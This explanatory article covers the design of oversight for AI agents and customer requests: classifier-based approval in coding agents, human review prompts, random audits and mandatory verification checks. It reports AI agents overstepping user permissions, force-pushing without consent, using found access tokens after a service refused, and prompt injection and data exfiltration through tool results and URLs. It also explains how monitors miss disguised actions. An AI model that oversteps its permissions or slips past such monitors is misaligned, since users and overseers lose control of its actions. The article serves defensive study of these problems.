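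The invented company could use this when one customer's request involves several changes. Suppose an agent proposes to replace an account's phone number, reset its password and redirect its refunds. Each change might look reasonable alone, but a reviewer who sees all three together can recognise a possible takeover. The company would still have to check the agent's later actions against the approved plan, because the agent could depart from it.

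Anthropic also has some evidence on the harm that gets through in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who allowed this use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The modes weren't randomly assigned, so people who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and its errors could also affect the comparison.

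### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets file reads and project edits through and sends most other actions to a two-stage classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code first applies any rules the user or organisation has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. It ignores permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach.

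The classifier assesses an action by its effect, not its wording. When an agent runs a script it has written, the command may look harmless, so the classifier evaluates what the script does. It also treats a chain of linked commands as one action. This makes it harder to hide a destructive step behind a harmless-sounding name.

A command's effect can also depend on facts that the command doesn't contain. Uploading code to a team's private repository may be routine, while uploading it to a public one could be a leak, so the classifier takes the repository's visibility into account. Before a command that would discard unsaved project changes runs, Claude Code itself checks whether any exist and gives the classifier the result, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's assurance that nothing important will be lost.

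### Leaving out the agent's explanation

The March classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's comments because an agent might use them to argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that a file certainly belonged to the agent. Anthropic also left out tool results, which are the main way for an attacker's instructions to enter a session. Excluding them protects the classifier from prompt injection. A separate check scans tool results for suspicious instructions before the agent reads them.

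This design can leave the classifier unable to tell whether an agent asked to cancel "my job" looked up the right job or guessed its number. Anthropic also tested a version that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of their requests.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent receives the user's messages, Codex's visible comments, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more evidence about where a file name or job number came from, but also exposes it to Codex's framing and to text an attacker may have written. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice across both products, so we don't know which works better.

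A reviewer at the invented company faces the same problem when a customer says they lost their phone while travelling. The explanation may help an honest customer, but it's also easy to make up. The company could show the reviewer the account's records first and label the explanation as unverified. The reviewer could then use it to decide what to check, without counting it as proof.

### What the second stage gains and loses

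The second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses in the March figures given earlier. Using both stages also produced more misses in a further test, shown in the last row below.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

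Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose the same rates held for the invented company's credential changes and each false alarm cost $4. Each day, the second stage would save about $640 in false alarms but let through about two more takeovers, costing roughly $4,200. It would save money overall only if fewer than about 1 in 640 changes were attacks.

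These figures come from an older system. The March classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode after outside red-team tests. The current rates may be better.

Most of these misses happened because the classifier misjudged what the user had permitted. It treated consent to part of an action as consent to the whole action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change. When the agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the classifier accepted the general request as permission. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

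The current rules are meant to make consent more specific. Anthropic explains that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but a direct request to force-push a particular branch does. An approval normally covers one action, and some actions stay blocked whatever the user says. OpenAI similarly limits a user's override to one retry of the exact action that its reviewer denied.

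Human reviewers can make the same mistake about consent. If a customer has proved their identity to ask about a bill, a reviewer may treat that as enough for a change of phone number. The review screen should therefore show what the customer has authorised and how strong the proof was. Approval should apply only to the exact change on the screen, so if the new phone number is edited after the review, the request should return to the reviewer.

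### Do better prompts help?

Better information greatly improved human review in one experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make a total of 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send an approved auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it had built the file from the full invoice records.

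Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

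In the final version, reviewers learned that the file came from the full records and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They weren't told whether this broke the user's rule. A monitor supplied the facts from its own record of events, never from the agent's account.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The effect of stating the consequence is less certain, plausibly anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either layout.

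Longer reviews can still be worth their cost. Suppose the company adopted the fullest prompt and its review cost doubled to $8. The break-even catch rate would rise to 40%. But if reviewers' catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, as in the experiment, they would prevent about $6 more in losses per request for an extra $4. The company shouldn't count on such a large gain, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful, and reviewers who see an attack once in a hundred requests may read less carefully.

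Plain language may help too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who didn't work in software and who supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies' tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to wording alone, and some participants may have allowed overreach because they welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

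Showing people fewer prompts didn't improve their decisions in this study. When a model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. Even 18 prompts may have been too few to cause much fatigue.

A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. An "ask" rule doesn't protect against a person's mistakes if it sends the decision back to that same person.

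### Choosing what reviewers see

The company should first remove requests that don't need a reviewer. OpenAI recommends adjusting an agent's boundaries so that common safe work can proceed without repeated review. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within those boundaries. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer approach in four of those cases, so a person had to consider only the other three. The automated reviewer missed about 10% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, and OpenAI warns that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

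At the invented company, software can reject credential changes before they reach a person if they lack a required identity check. But the company shouldn't shorten the queue by dropping requests because they sound routine, since attackers can make their requests sound routine too.

The review screen should then describe each request by its effect, as the company's list of actions already does. For a new phone number, it should also show that whoever holds that number may be able to get into the account.

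The supporting facts should come from the company's systems. The reviewer could see when the account's credentials last changed, which identity checks the customer passed, and whether the new phone number already belongs to other accounts. The screen should also show when a record is missing. In a separate test of the monitor by Hossain and colleagues, its detection of harm spread over several steps fell from 86% to 64% when records were incomplete. A reviewer who saw no warning could easily have mistaken the missing evidence for a sign of safety.

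A clearer screen can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display of an agent's steps increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. The company should judge a new screen by how many planted takeovers reviewers catch and how many honest customers they refuse, rather than by whether reviewers like it.

Warnings work better when they interrupt people, but most people may still miss the problem. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with compromised AI agents. Only 8.6% detected a problem after a notice at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every response and 25.0% when an alert interrupted them. If every request triggered an alert, reviewers would soon treat alerts as routine, so the company should reserve them for specific conflicts in its records,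 such as a new phone number that already belongs to several unrelated accounts.

People can sustain careful review most easily when they review only a small set of important actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this, and engineers elsewhere who personally approve messages to other people. These are customer stories published by Anthropic, so they don't show how many mistakes the engineers catch. Claude Code also lets an organisation require a person's approval for chosen commands. This rule may miss a command that the agent writes differently, so for stricter enforcement Anthropic recommends a check that inspects the whole command.

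## Auditing a random sample of what passed as routine

Reviewers can judge only the requests that reach them. When a disguised request takes the routine path, a better review screen doesn't help, and the company may never learn that anything went wrong. In a randomized audit, the company selects requests at random from those that passed as routine and checks each one closely, which gives it another chance to catch the disguised ones.

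An audit is meant to measure how much harm the escalation rule misses, and also to catch some attackers and deter those with enough to lose from being caught. A few hundred checks can give a useful measurement, but deterrence may require auditing at least half of all requests.

### Why reviewing escalated cases can't reveal the miss rate

To calculate the miss rate, the company needs to know how many harmful requests got through, but reviewing escalated cases shows only how many the rule caught. Suppose reviewers at the invented company find eight takeover attempts a day. The miss rate is zero if those were the only attempts, but 60% if another 12 a day went through as general enquiries. The reviewers' records would be the same in both cases, even after another year of reviewing the same queue.

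*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to 1983 medical research by Begg and Greenes, who called it verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the same problem in machine learning in 2017, calling it selective labels.

The gap also affects training, because a company that trains its next classifier on reviewed cases teaches it mainly about attacks the old one caught. The missed attacks may be quite different. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines errors in data labelled by AI, concludes that only reading the unflagged records can show how many misses there are and how they differ from the rest.

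*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes a way to validate algorithms that search electronic health records. Researchers review every record the algorithm flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. They then scale up the results from the sample, so if they read one unflagged record in ten, they count each miss they find as ten.

Suppose a rule based on wording escalates half of the company's credential changes. Over ten days, reviewers check the 10,000 escalated changes and find 80 takeover attempts. Auditors check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 changes that were not escalated and find 12. That suggests about 120 attempts got through, so the estimated miss rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The estimate depends on only 12 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Even 44% would mean the rule is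 failing badly, and the company could not have learned this from the 80 caught attempts alone.

### What a clean audit proves

An audit that finds nothing is also informative. If a share h of routine requests is harmful, the chance that m randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − h)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for h gives approximately

h = 3/m

After m clean audits, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/m.

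Suppose from here on that all 2,000 daily credential changes pass as routine, including the 20 takeover attempts. If the company audits 200 of them and finds no takeover attempts, the upper bound on their share is 1.5%, which doesn't rule out the true share of 1%. A sample of this size would miss all 20 attempts on about one day in eight.

The number of audits the company needs depends on the decision it has to make. With a perfect reviewer, a $4 review pays for itself when more than 0.2% of credential changes are takeovers costing $2,000 each. To show that the share is below 0.2%, the company needs 1,500 audits that find no takeovers, which takes eight days at 200 a day. The audits have to continue after that, because the result applies only to those eight days and an attacker who finds a weakness on the ninth can raise the rate overnight.

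When harm is rare, the auditor's own false alarms also become a serious problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels sampled content. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the items it flags are acceptable. Even if it misses 10% of the real violations, the rate it reports will be 90% too high.

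The company can correct for this if it knows the auditor's error rates. Let r be the share of harmful cases the auditor recognises and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The true share is then

(reported share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the model's reported share is 0.19%, and the correction brings it back to 0.1%. To estimate r and f, the company needs a more carefully labelled subsample. When f is close to the reported share, a small error in f can make the corrected share badly wrong.

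### Sampling by what the software did

The company can audit a fixed share of all its traffic, or it can divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and audit some more heavily than others. The second method, stratified sampling, works much better here because the takeovers are all in one small group.

| | 1% of all traffic | 10% of completed credential changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a day | 1,000 | 200 |
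| Cost at $4 a check | $4,000 | $800 |
| Takeovers found a day, on average | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of examining at least one that day | 18% | 88% |
| Cost per takeover found | $20,000 | $400 |

The fourth row comes from a general formula. If each request has an independent chance q of an audit, the chance of examining at least one of n harmful requests is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Each harmful request escapes with probability 1 − q, so all n escape with probability (1 − q)^n.

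Stratifying also reduces the share of findings that are false. If an auditor recognises 90% of takeovers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, about 10% of its findings among credential changes would be false, compared with about 85% in the sample of all traffic.

The strata have to come from logs of what the software did, because the escalation rule's classes contain the mistakes the audit is meant to find. If all 20 attackers disguise their requests as general enquiries, the rule's "credential change" class contains only the 1,980 legitimate changes. Auditing 10% of that class would cost almost $800 a day and find none of the attacks. But a log of completed actions shows that the phone number on an account changed, whatever the customer said to the assistant.

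The list of sensitive actions may be incomplete, so the company should also audit a small random sample of the other requests. Checking 0.1% of those 98,000 requests would cost about $392 a day. This is a weak safeguard, because if 20 takeovers a day used an action missing from the list, the audit would find only about one every 50 days. Each one found would also add 1,000 cases to the estimated total, so the estimate would fluctuate widely.

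Over ten days, the audit would find about 20 takeovers in 2,000 checks, which puts the harmful share between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Even the lower figure is well above the 0.2% at which review becomes worthwhile, so the company needs to review every credential change. Audits on this scale can't replace that review, because finding two takeovers a day leaves 18 undiscovered.

### How soon an audit could have found the Instagram flaw

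A small random audit can quickly find a flaw that attackers are exploiting heavily, as the Instagram takeovers illustrate. If Meta had audited a random 1% of completed password resets, it would have had an even chance of examining at least one takeover after 69 of them (1 − 0.99^69 is just over 50%) and a 95% chance after 298.

The Maine Attorney General's listing implies an average of about 460 takeovers a day. At that pace, 69 takeovers would take less than four hours and 298 would take about 16 hours, whereas the flaw lasted six weeks.

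That comparison probably makes the audit look more effective than it would have been. Attackers may have started slowly, and at five takeovers a day, reaching 69 would have taken two weeks. The calculation also assumes that every reset had the same independent chance of selection, and that auditors examined each selected reset immediately and recognised the problem. The total is an upper bound on the number of accounts intruders entered, so the average may be too high. On the other hand, auditors could also have found the faulty resets that two-factor authentication later made useless.

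This case should have been fairly easy to recognize for an auditor who had both the link's destination and the account's record. The auditor could have seen the mismatched addresses that Meta reported, though some honest owners might also have supplied a new address. With only the conversation, the auditor might have seen an ordinary request for help.

By recognising even one case, Meta could have done more than recover that account. It could have searched its logs for every other reset with the same mismatch, then switched off the tool. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it ran random audits or how many resets the tool performed in total, so we don't know how much work a 1% audit would have taken.

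### When an audit deters an attacker

An attacker weighs the gain from a successful request, G, against the loss from getting caught, F. If the audit also takes away the gain, an attempt is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × F

This is zero or less when

q ≥ G/(G + F)

The attacker can gain much less than the company loses. For example, a takeover that costs the company $2,000 might be worth $500 to the attacker.

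| What a caught attacker loses | F | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| A throwaway account | $5 | 99% |
| A deposit | $500 | 50% |
| An established account with paid-up services | $4,500 | 10% |
| A job | $49,500 | 1% |

A 1% audit could deter an employee from misusing customer records, but it would hardly affect a stranger with a new account, for whom an audit would have to check every request to be effective.

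The table also understates the audit rates needed when audits happen after the fact. If the attacker has already sold the account, an audit can impose F but can't recover G, so the condition becomes q ≥ G/F. The required rate is still about 1% for the employee, but it rises to 100% for the customer with a $500 deposit, and no audit rate deters the stranger. Holding the benefit back until the audit is over restores the original formula but makes honest customers wait.

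Auditors' mistakes also weaken deterrence. If auditors recognise only half of the takeovers they examine, the company has to double its audit rate to compensate, which is impossible if the rate was already above 50%.

Random audits are more likely to catch a large campaign than a single attempt. Suppose one person takes over 50 accounts and directs their login codes to the same phone number. At a 10% audit rate, the chance of examining at least one of the 50 is 99.5%, and a search for that phone number would uncover the rest. The attacker can use a different number for each account, but that takes money and effort, so auditing helps the company even when it never learns who is responsible.

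### From costly verification to audit games

The theory of random audits grew out of a problem in finance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and a firm whose earnings only the firm can observe. An audit would show the investor the firm's earnings, but the firm bears the cost. Without an audit, the firm would always claim whichever earnings let it pay least. If the contract has to specify in advance exactly which outcomes lead to an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed amount when it does well, and is audited only when it does badly and defaults.

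Townsend then showed that random audits can be better. In the example, every report of low earnings leads to an audit, and a firm that lies about high earnings loses everything. That punishment is harsher than necessary to keep the firm honest, so the investor can audit slightly fewer low reports without making lies worthwhile, and the firm saves the cost of the skipped audits. Likewise, in the formula for q, a larger F allows a lower audit rate.

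*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) added an adversary who chooses where to attack. Its main example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment, and the employee responds with the most profitable violation. The model assumes the employee knows this policy, either because the hospital published it or the employee worked it out by watching.

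A random audit is harder to avoid than a fixed threshold. Someone who knows that banks report cash transactions over $10,000 can stay below that amount, but knowing that the company audits 10% of credential changes doesn't reveal which ones. An attacker can still switch to a type of action with a lower audit rate. In the hospital model's best solution, the hospital doesn't audit targets that are unattractive even without audits, and it divides its audits among the rest so that no target offers a better payoff than the one the adversary chooses. The company should likewise audit more heavily the actions that are worth more to an attacker, as well as those that would do the company more harm.

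The hospital also can't simply make the punishment enormous, because severe fines can make a workplace fearful and less productive. Blocki and colleagues include this harm in their model. The company has a similar reason for restraint, since its auditors will sometimes accuse an honest customer. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain cases, and to punishments that vary by target. This is closer to a real company, where someone who can judge a refund may know little about account security.

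*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a population of people who might lie. Its example is a US benefit programme that pays only applicants who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't check everyone, so it commits to audit rates for different reports. An applicant's expected payoff from lying is the payment minus the audit rate times the penalty. If the penalty equals G + F, this gives the same threshold as before.

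The paper judges each policy by the worst result that could follow when every applicant acts in their own interest. In one numerical example, an honest applicant with the weaker claim receives 1. A false claim brings 2, minus 4 if it is audited, so lying and honesty are equally attractive when the audit rate is exactly 25%. At that rate, everyone with the weaker claim might lie, leaving the agency a payoff of 0.25. Just above 25%, they all tell the truth and the agency's payoff is almost 1.9. A company should therefore audit somewhat more than the formula requires, particularly since it can only guess at G and F.

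Das and colleagues also find that the best policy sometimes tolerates lying, because the audits needed to prevent it would cost too much. Under their main assumptions, an agency that adjusts its audit rates after seeing the pattern of reports does no better than one that fixes them in advance. This result is less reassuring for an escalation rule because the model, like Townsend's, assumes that an audit always detects a lie. Disguise is designed to make verification imperfect, a case they leave as an open problem.

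### Evidence from Danish tax audits

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that tested both purposes of an audit on a stratified and representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

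The first-year audits measured evasion without the selection problem, because officials had not picked people who looked suspicious. The researchers found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported most income, the overall evasion rate was modest.

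The experiment also found that people who had been audited reported more of their own income the next year, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit. The letters had a larger deterrent effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Neither audits nor letters changed the income that third parties reported, presumably because taxpayers could hide very little of it in the first place.

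Random assignment makes this strong evidence that audits can change behaviour. But the tax authority knew who these people were, they could not abandon their identities after getting caught, and most were ordinary taxpayers rather than professional criminals. The deterrent effect should therefore carry over better to a company's employees and long-standing customers than to strangers with disposable accounts. The audits also measured only the evasion that officials could detect, so the estimates may omit income that left no trace.

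The difference between the two kinds of income is at least as useful to a designer as the deterrent effect. People cheated very little when someone else supplied the evidence, even without a threatening letter. Independent records made lying difficult, rather than just riskier as audits did. This supports basing an escalation rule on evidence the requester doesn't control, and using audits to test claims that such evidence doesn't cover.

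### When the auditor sees only the disguise

An auditor who reads the same message as the escalation rule may make the same mistake. Suppose 20 credential changes a day are really takeovers, and the company's auditors recognise only 13.6% of the takeovers they examine, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. If they audited 10% of credential changes, they would find about one takeover every four days instead of two a day. Multiplying by ten to estimate the total would then give fewer than three takeovers a day instead of 20.

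Clean audits also provide weaker evidence. If auditors recognise a share s of harmful cases, the upper bound rises from 3/m to 3/(m × s). After 1,500 clean audits by these auditors, the company could conclude only that fewer than about 1.5% of credential changes are takeovers, instead of 0.2%. It can estimate s by planting takeover attempts in the audit sample, but the estimate will be too high if real attempts are better disguised than the planted ones.

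Auditors need evidence that the escalation rule didn't have or didn't use. For a credential change, this could include the account's earlier contact details, other accounts that share the new phone number, and later activity on the account. A later audit may catch cases that an immediate one would miss, because a change of phone number looks much more suspicious if the account sends all its refunds to a new destination the next day.

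The company also has to choose whether to sample individual tasks or whole sessions or accounts. If someone divides a harmful project into 50 small tasks, auditing a random 1% of tasks gives a 39% chance of examining at least one. But the auditor would then see a single harmless-looking task. Auditing a whole session or account takes more work, but it gives the auditor a chance to understand what the tasks accomplish together.

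### Harm that an audit finds too late

Most audits happen after the request has gone through. That is acceptable if the company can reverse a refund or restore a record, but other losses are permanent. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned Instagram users that an intruder might also have had access to their connected Facebook or Threads accounts. Resetting the password gave owners back control of their accounts, but it couldn't make their messages private again if an intruder had read them.

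The company could instead hold each sampled request until an auditor has checked it. At a 10% audit rate, this would prevent about two of the 20 takeovers each day and delay around 198 honest customers.

Random audits are weakest against a single disastrous request, because auditing 1% of requests misses it 99% of the time. Even if 3,000 randomly sampled requests all prove routine, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of disguised requests is still about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. That rate would be intolerable for actions where one successful request could kill people, so the company has to check every request for such an action before it goes through.

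Audits also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Auditing 1% of all traffic exposes the records of about 1,000 honest customers a day, while auditing 10% of credential changes exposes about 198, so the stratified sample protects privacy better and costs less. The company can reduce the intrusion further by showing auditors only what they need to judge the action. Someone checking a password reset has to see where the link went and which addresses belonged to the account, but has no reason to open the customer's private messages.

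If auditors can settle a case just by comparing two fields, the company has little reason to compare them only in a random sample. Software can compare the fields for every request at almost no cost, and without anyone reading the customer's records.

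## Verifying every sensitive action, however minor it seems

Comparing the two addresses on every password reset is an example of stake-independent verification, a check that runs on every action of a given type, regardless of the system's estimate of the stakes. The invented company could similarly require fresh proof of identity for each of its 2,000 daily credential changes. A customer who calls the change a minor correction would face the same check as one who calls it an emergency.

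### Where the check runs

The check belongs in the system that carries out the action, after the AI assistant has decided what to do and where it can't influence the result. When a customer asks to change a phone number, the software that updates the account record should do the check. It should use information from the company's own systems, such as which account the customer logged in to, and ignore the assistant's summary of the conversation. An attacker might still persuade the assistant to request the change, but the assistant can't supply the proof needed to pass the check.

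Putting the check in the software that changes a number also covers every route to that change, because the website, the phone app, the staff's tools and the assistant all have to use that software. A check inside the assistant would cover only the changes made through the assistant.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a version of this arrangement for AI agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its tools. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy doesn't expressly allow. AWS says this works the same way however a company has built its agent, because the gateway evaluates calls outside the agent's code. The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, so the company must also make sure the agent can't reach the tools any other way.

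AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes an example policy that lets only a user named John issue refunds. The description allows refunds of $500 or less, but the policy code requires an amount below $500, so John couldn't refund exactly $500. That mistake would only inconvenience John, but a mistake that made a rule too permissive could let a harmful request through, so a company should test its rules at their limits.

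### Written rules and enforced rules

An easier alternative is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file for coding agents with a gate, a simple non-AI filter that blocks forbidden requests. It tested three agents in four situations that tempted them to break a rule, such as when a service refused a request but a forbidden alternative would have worked. The gate covered three of the four situations.

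With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked every attempt, including seven requests in a single run. In another 45 runs, Dhuri used no gate and gave the agents a neutral file without relevant rules. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of those runs, though the service refused them in three of the seven.

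This doesn't show how effective written rules are on their own. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the agents with the rules file always ran behind the gate at these three temptations, so nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without the gate. The file may have helped. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found. With the file, the gate blocked one attempt to use such a token, and none reached the service. Five runs are too few to tell whether the file made the difference. That agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, also made all five of the blocked attempts.

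The study's ordinary coding tasks give a better reason not to rely on written rules. OpenAI's Codex read one line of the file more strictly than the other agents, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Agents may interpret the same written rule differently, while a gate applies the same check to all of them, though it can block only what its designer thought to list.

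### Choosing the actions in advance

One objection is that someone still has to judge the stakes to decide which actions need a check, and the method was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The usual reply is that the company makes the judgement in advance for a whole type of action, so no single requester can change it.

Verifying every sensitive action works well against disguised requests, because software can detect whether a request would change a phone number, however the requester describes it or splits it up.

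The rule is less effective if the company leaves an action off its list, because everyone can then perform that action unchecked. Blocking by default, as the AWS gateway does, makes such mistakes less dangerous. If the company adds a tool and forgets to write a policy for it, the tool doesn't work, and somebody will probably complain before an attacker can use it.

Exceptions are another weakness. No single customer can change the list, but years of complaints might lead the company to let staff waive the check for people who seem genuine. Staff would then be judging requests by their stories again. In the SIM-swap experiment, representatives at two carriers let callers through without a successful check in nine of 20 calls. The software should therefore not let staff waive the check, and customers who fail it should go through a recovery procedure with its own checks.

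### What each kind of check proves

The most familiar checks confirm who is making the request. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the customer's device uses to answer a challenge from the company's website. It won't work on an imitation site, and the customer has no code to read out to a fraudster. A code sent by text or email is weaker, but it still helps if the company sends it only to a contact already on file.

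Proof of identity doesn't show that a customer has the right to do what they ask. Someone could log in with their own passkey and request a new phone number on a stranger's account. So the software also has to check that the person has authority over the particular account, record or payment. Meta's recovery tool lacked this kind of check. For employees, the software also has to check that a permission is still in force, since a manager may have withdrawn it that morning.

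Fixed limits reduce the loss when the other checks fail. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a support worker who can give customers refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so software caps what each customer can receive. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a human in the same job would need. The invented company's cap on unreviewed refunds limits a customer who completely deceives its assistant to $100 a month. A cap is less useful for phone number changes, because a single change can transfer the whole account.

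For such changes, the company can notify the owner and wait before acting. The notice has to go to contact details that were on file before the request. The two steps work best together because a notice without a delay may reach the owner after the attacker has emptied the account, and an owner who isn't notified has no reason to object.

### NIST's rules for account recovery

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply these ideas to people who can no longer log in. The guidelines are written for US government services, but other organisations can adopt them. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2025 edition revised the requirements for account recovery and notifications. That edition recognises four recovery methods.

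| Method | How it works | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The customer keeps a code on paper or otherwise offline | At least 64 random bits, and usable once |
| Issued code | The provider sends a code to a recovery address | Valid for 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post (30 outside the contiguous US) |
| Recovery contact | The provider sends a code to a trusted person the customer has named | May stay valid 24 hours longer |
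| Repeated identity proofing | The customer repeats part of the original identity check | Available only if the provider checked their identity before |

A provider must offer at least one of these four recovery methods. Recovery through a support agent isn't one of them, and a provider must analyse the risk and document its decision before offering it. A new recovery address is valid only after the customer enters a confirmation code sent to it, unless the provider verified the address during the original identity check.

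If an account supports two-factor login at NIST's second assurance level, one code isn't enough. The customer must do one of the following:

- present two codes obtained by different methods
- present one code and use a single login factor already linked to the account, such as a password
- repeat the identity check.

A text code and an email code don't appear to qualify as a pair, because both are issued codes. An impostor who has taken over a phone number would therefore need a second kind of proof, though a stolen password might be enough.

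Every recovery also triggers a notice with instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. Providers must support at least two notification addresses per account and notify all of them, though they can usually skip postal addresses. They must send a letter if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code, since an impostor may control that address.

NIST also has a rule for adding a new login method, such as another passkey, to an account that still works. The customer must first log in at the highest level the account supports or the level the new method will provide, whichever is lower. This prevents someone with weak proof from adding a strong credential of their own.

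### The lockout calculation

Suppose each automatic identity check costs the company $0.10, so checking all 2,000 credential changes costs $200 a day. Of the 1,980 honest customers, 3% fail because they have lost a phone or can't reach an old email address. Assisted recovery for these roughly 59 people costs $30 each, or about $1,800. If the check blocks 95% of the 20 takeover attempts, it prevents $38,000 in losses.

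The company gains about $36,000 a day. It would gain only $32,000 if it sent every change to a perfect human reviewer, because each review costs $4. These figures are assumptions, and some affect the result more than others.

| Assumption | Losses prevented | Cost of checks and recovery | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $38,000 | $2,000 | $36,000 |
| 10% of honest customers fail | $38,000 | $6,100 | $31,900 |
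| Each assisted recovery costs $300 | $38,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| The check blocks only half of takeovers | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Only one takeover attempt a day | $1,900 | $2,000 | −$100 |

Even in the first row, locking out honest customers costs about nine times as much as running the checks. NIST recommends encouraging people to keep at least two separate ways to log in. If that reduced the failure rate from 3% to 1%, about 40 fewer people a day would need help.

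With the original figures, the check is worth making when more than about 1 in 1,900 changes is a takeover attempt, so the company can decide whether credential changes belong on its list without a precise estimate of the risk. It still needs a reason to include each type of action, because checking all 100,000 daily requests this way would lock out about 3,000 people a day.

### Checking links before an agent opens them

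AI agents take some actions that customers never see, such as loading a web page in the background. If an attacker tricks an agent into loading a web address that contains part of a private document, whoever runs the site can read that part in the site's logs.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check called Safe Url. OpenAI builds an index of public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index. An address that was already public is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't there, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning before the address loads.

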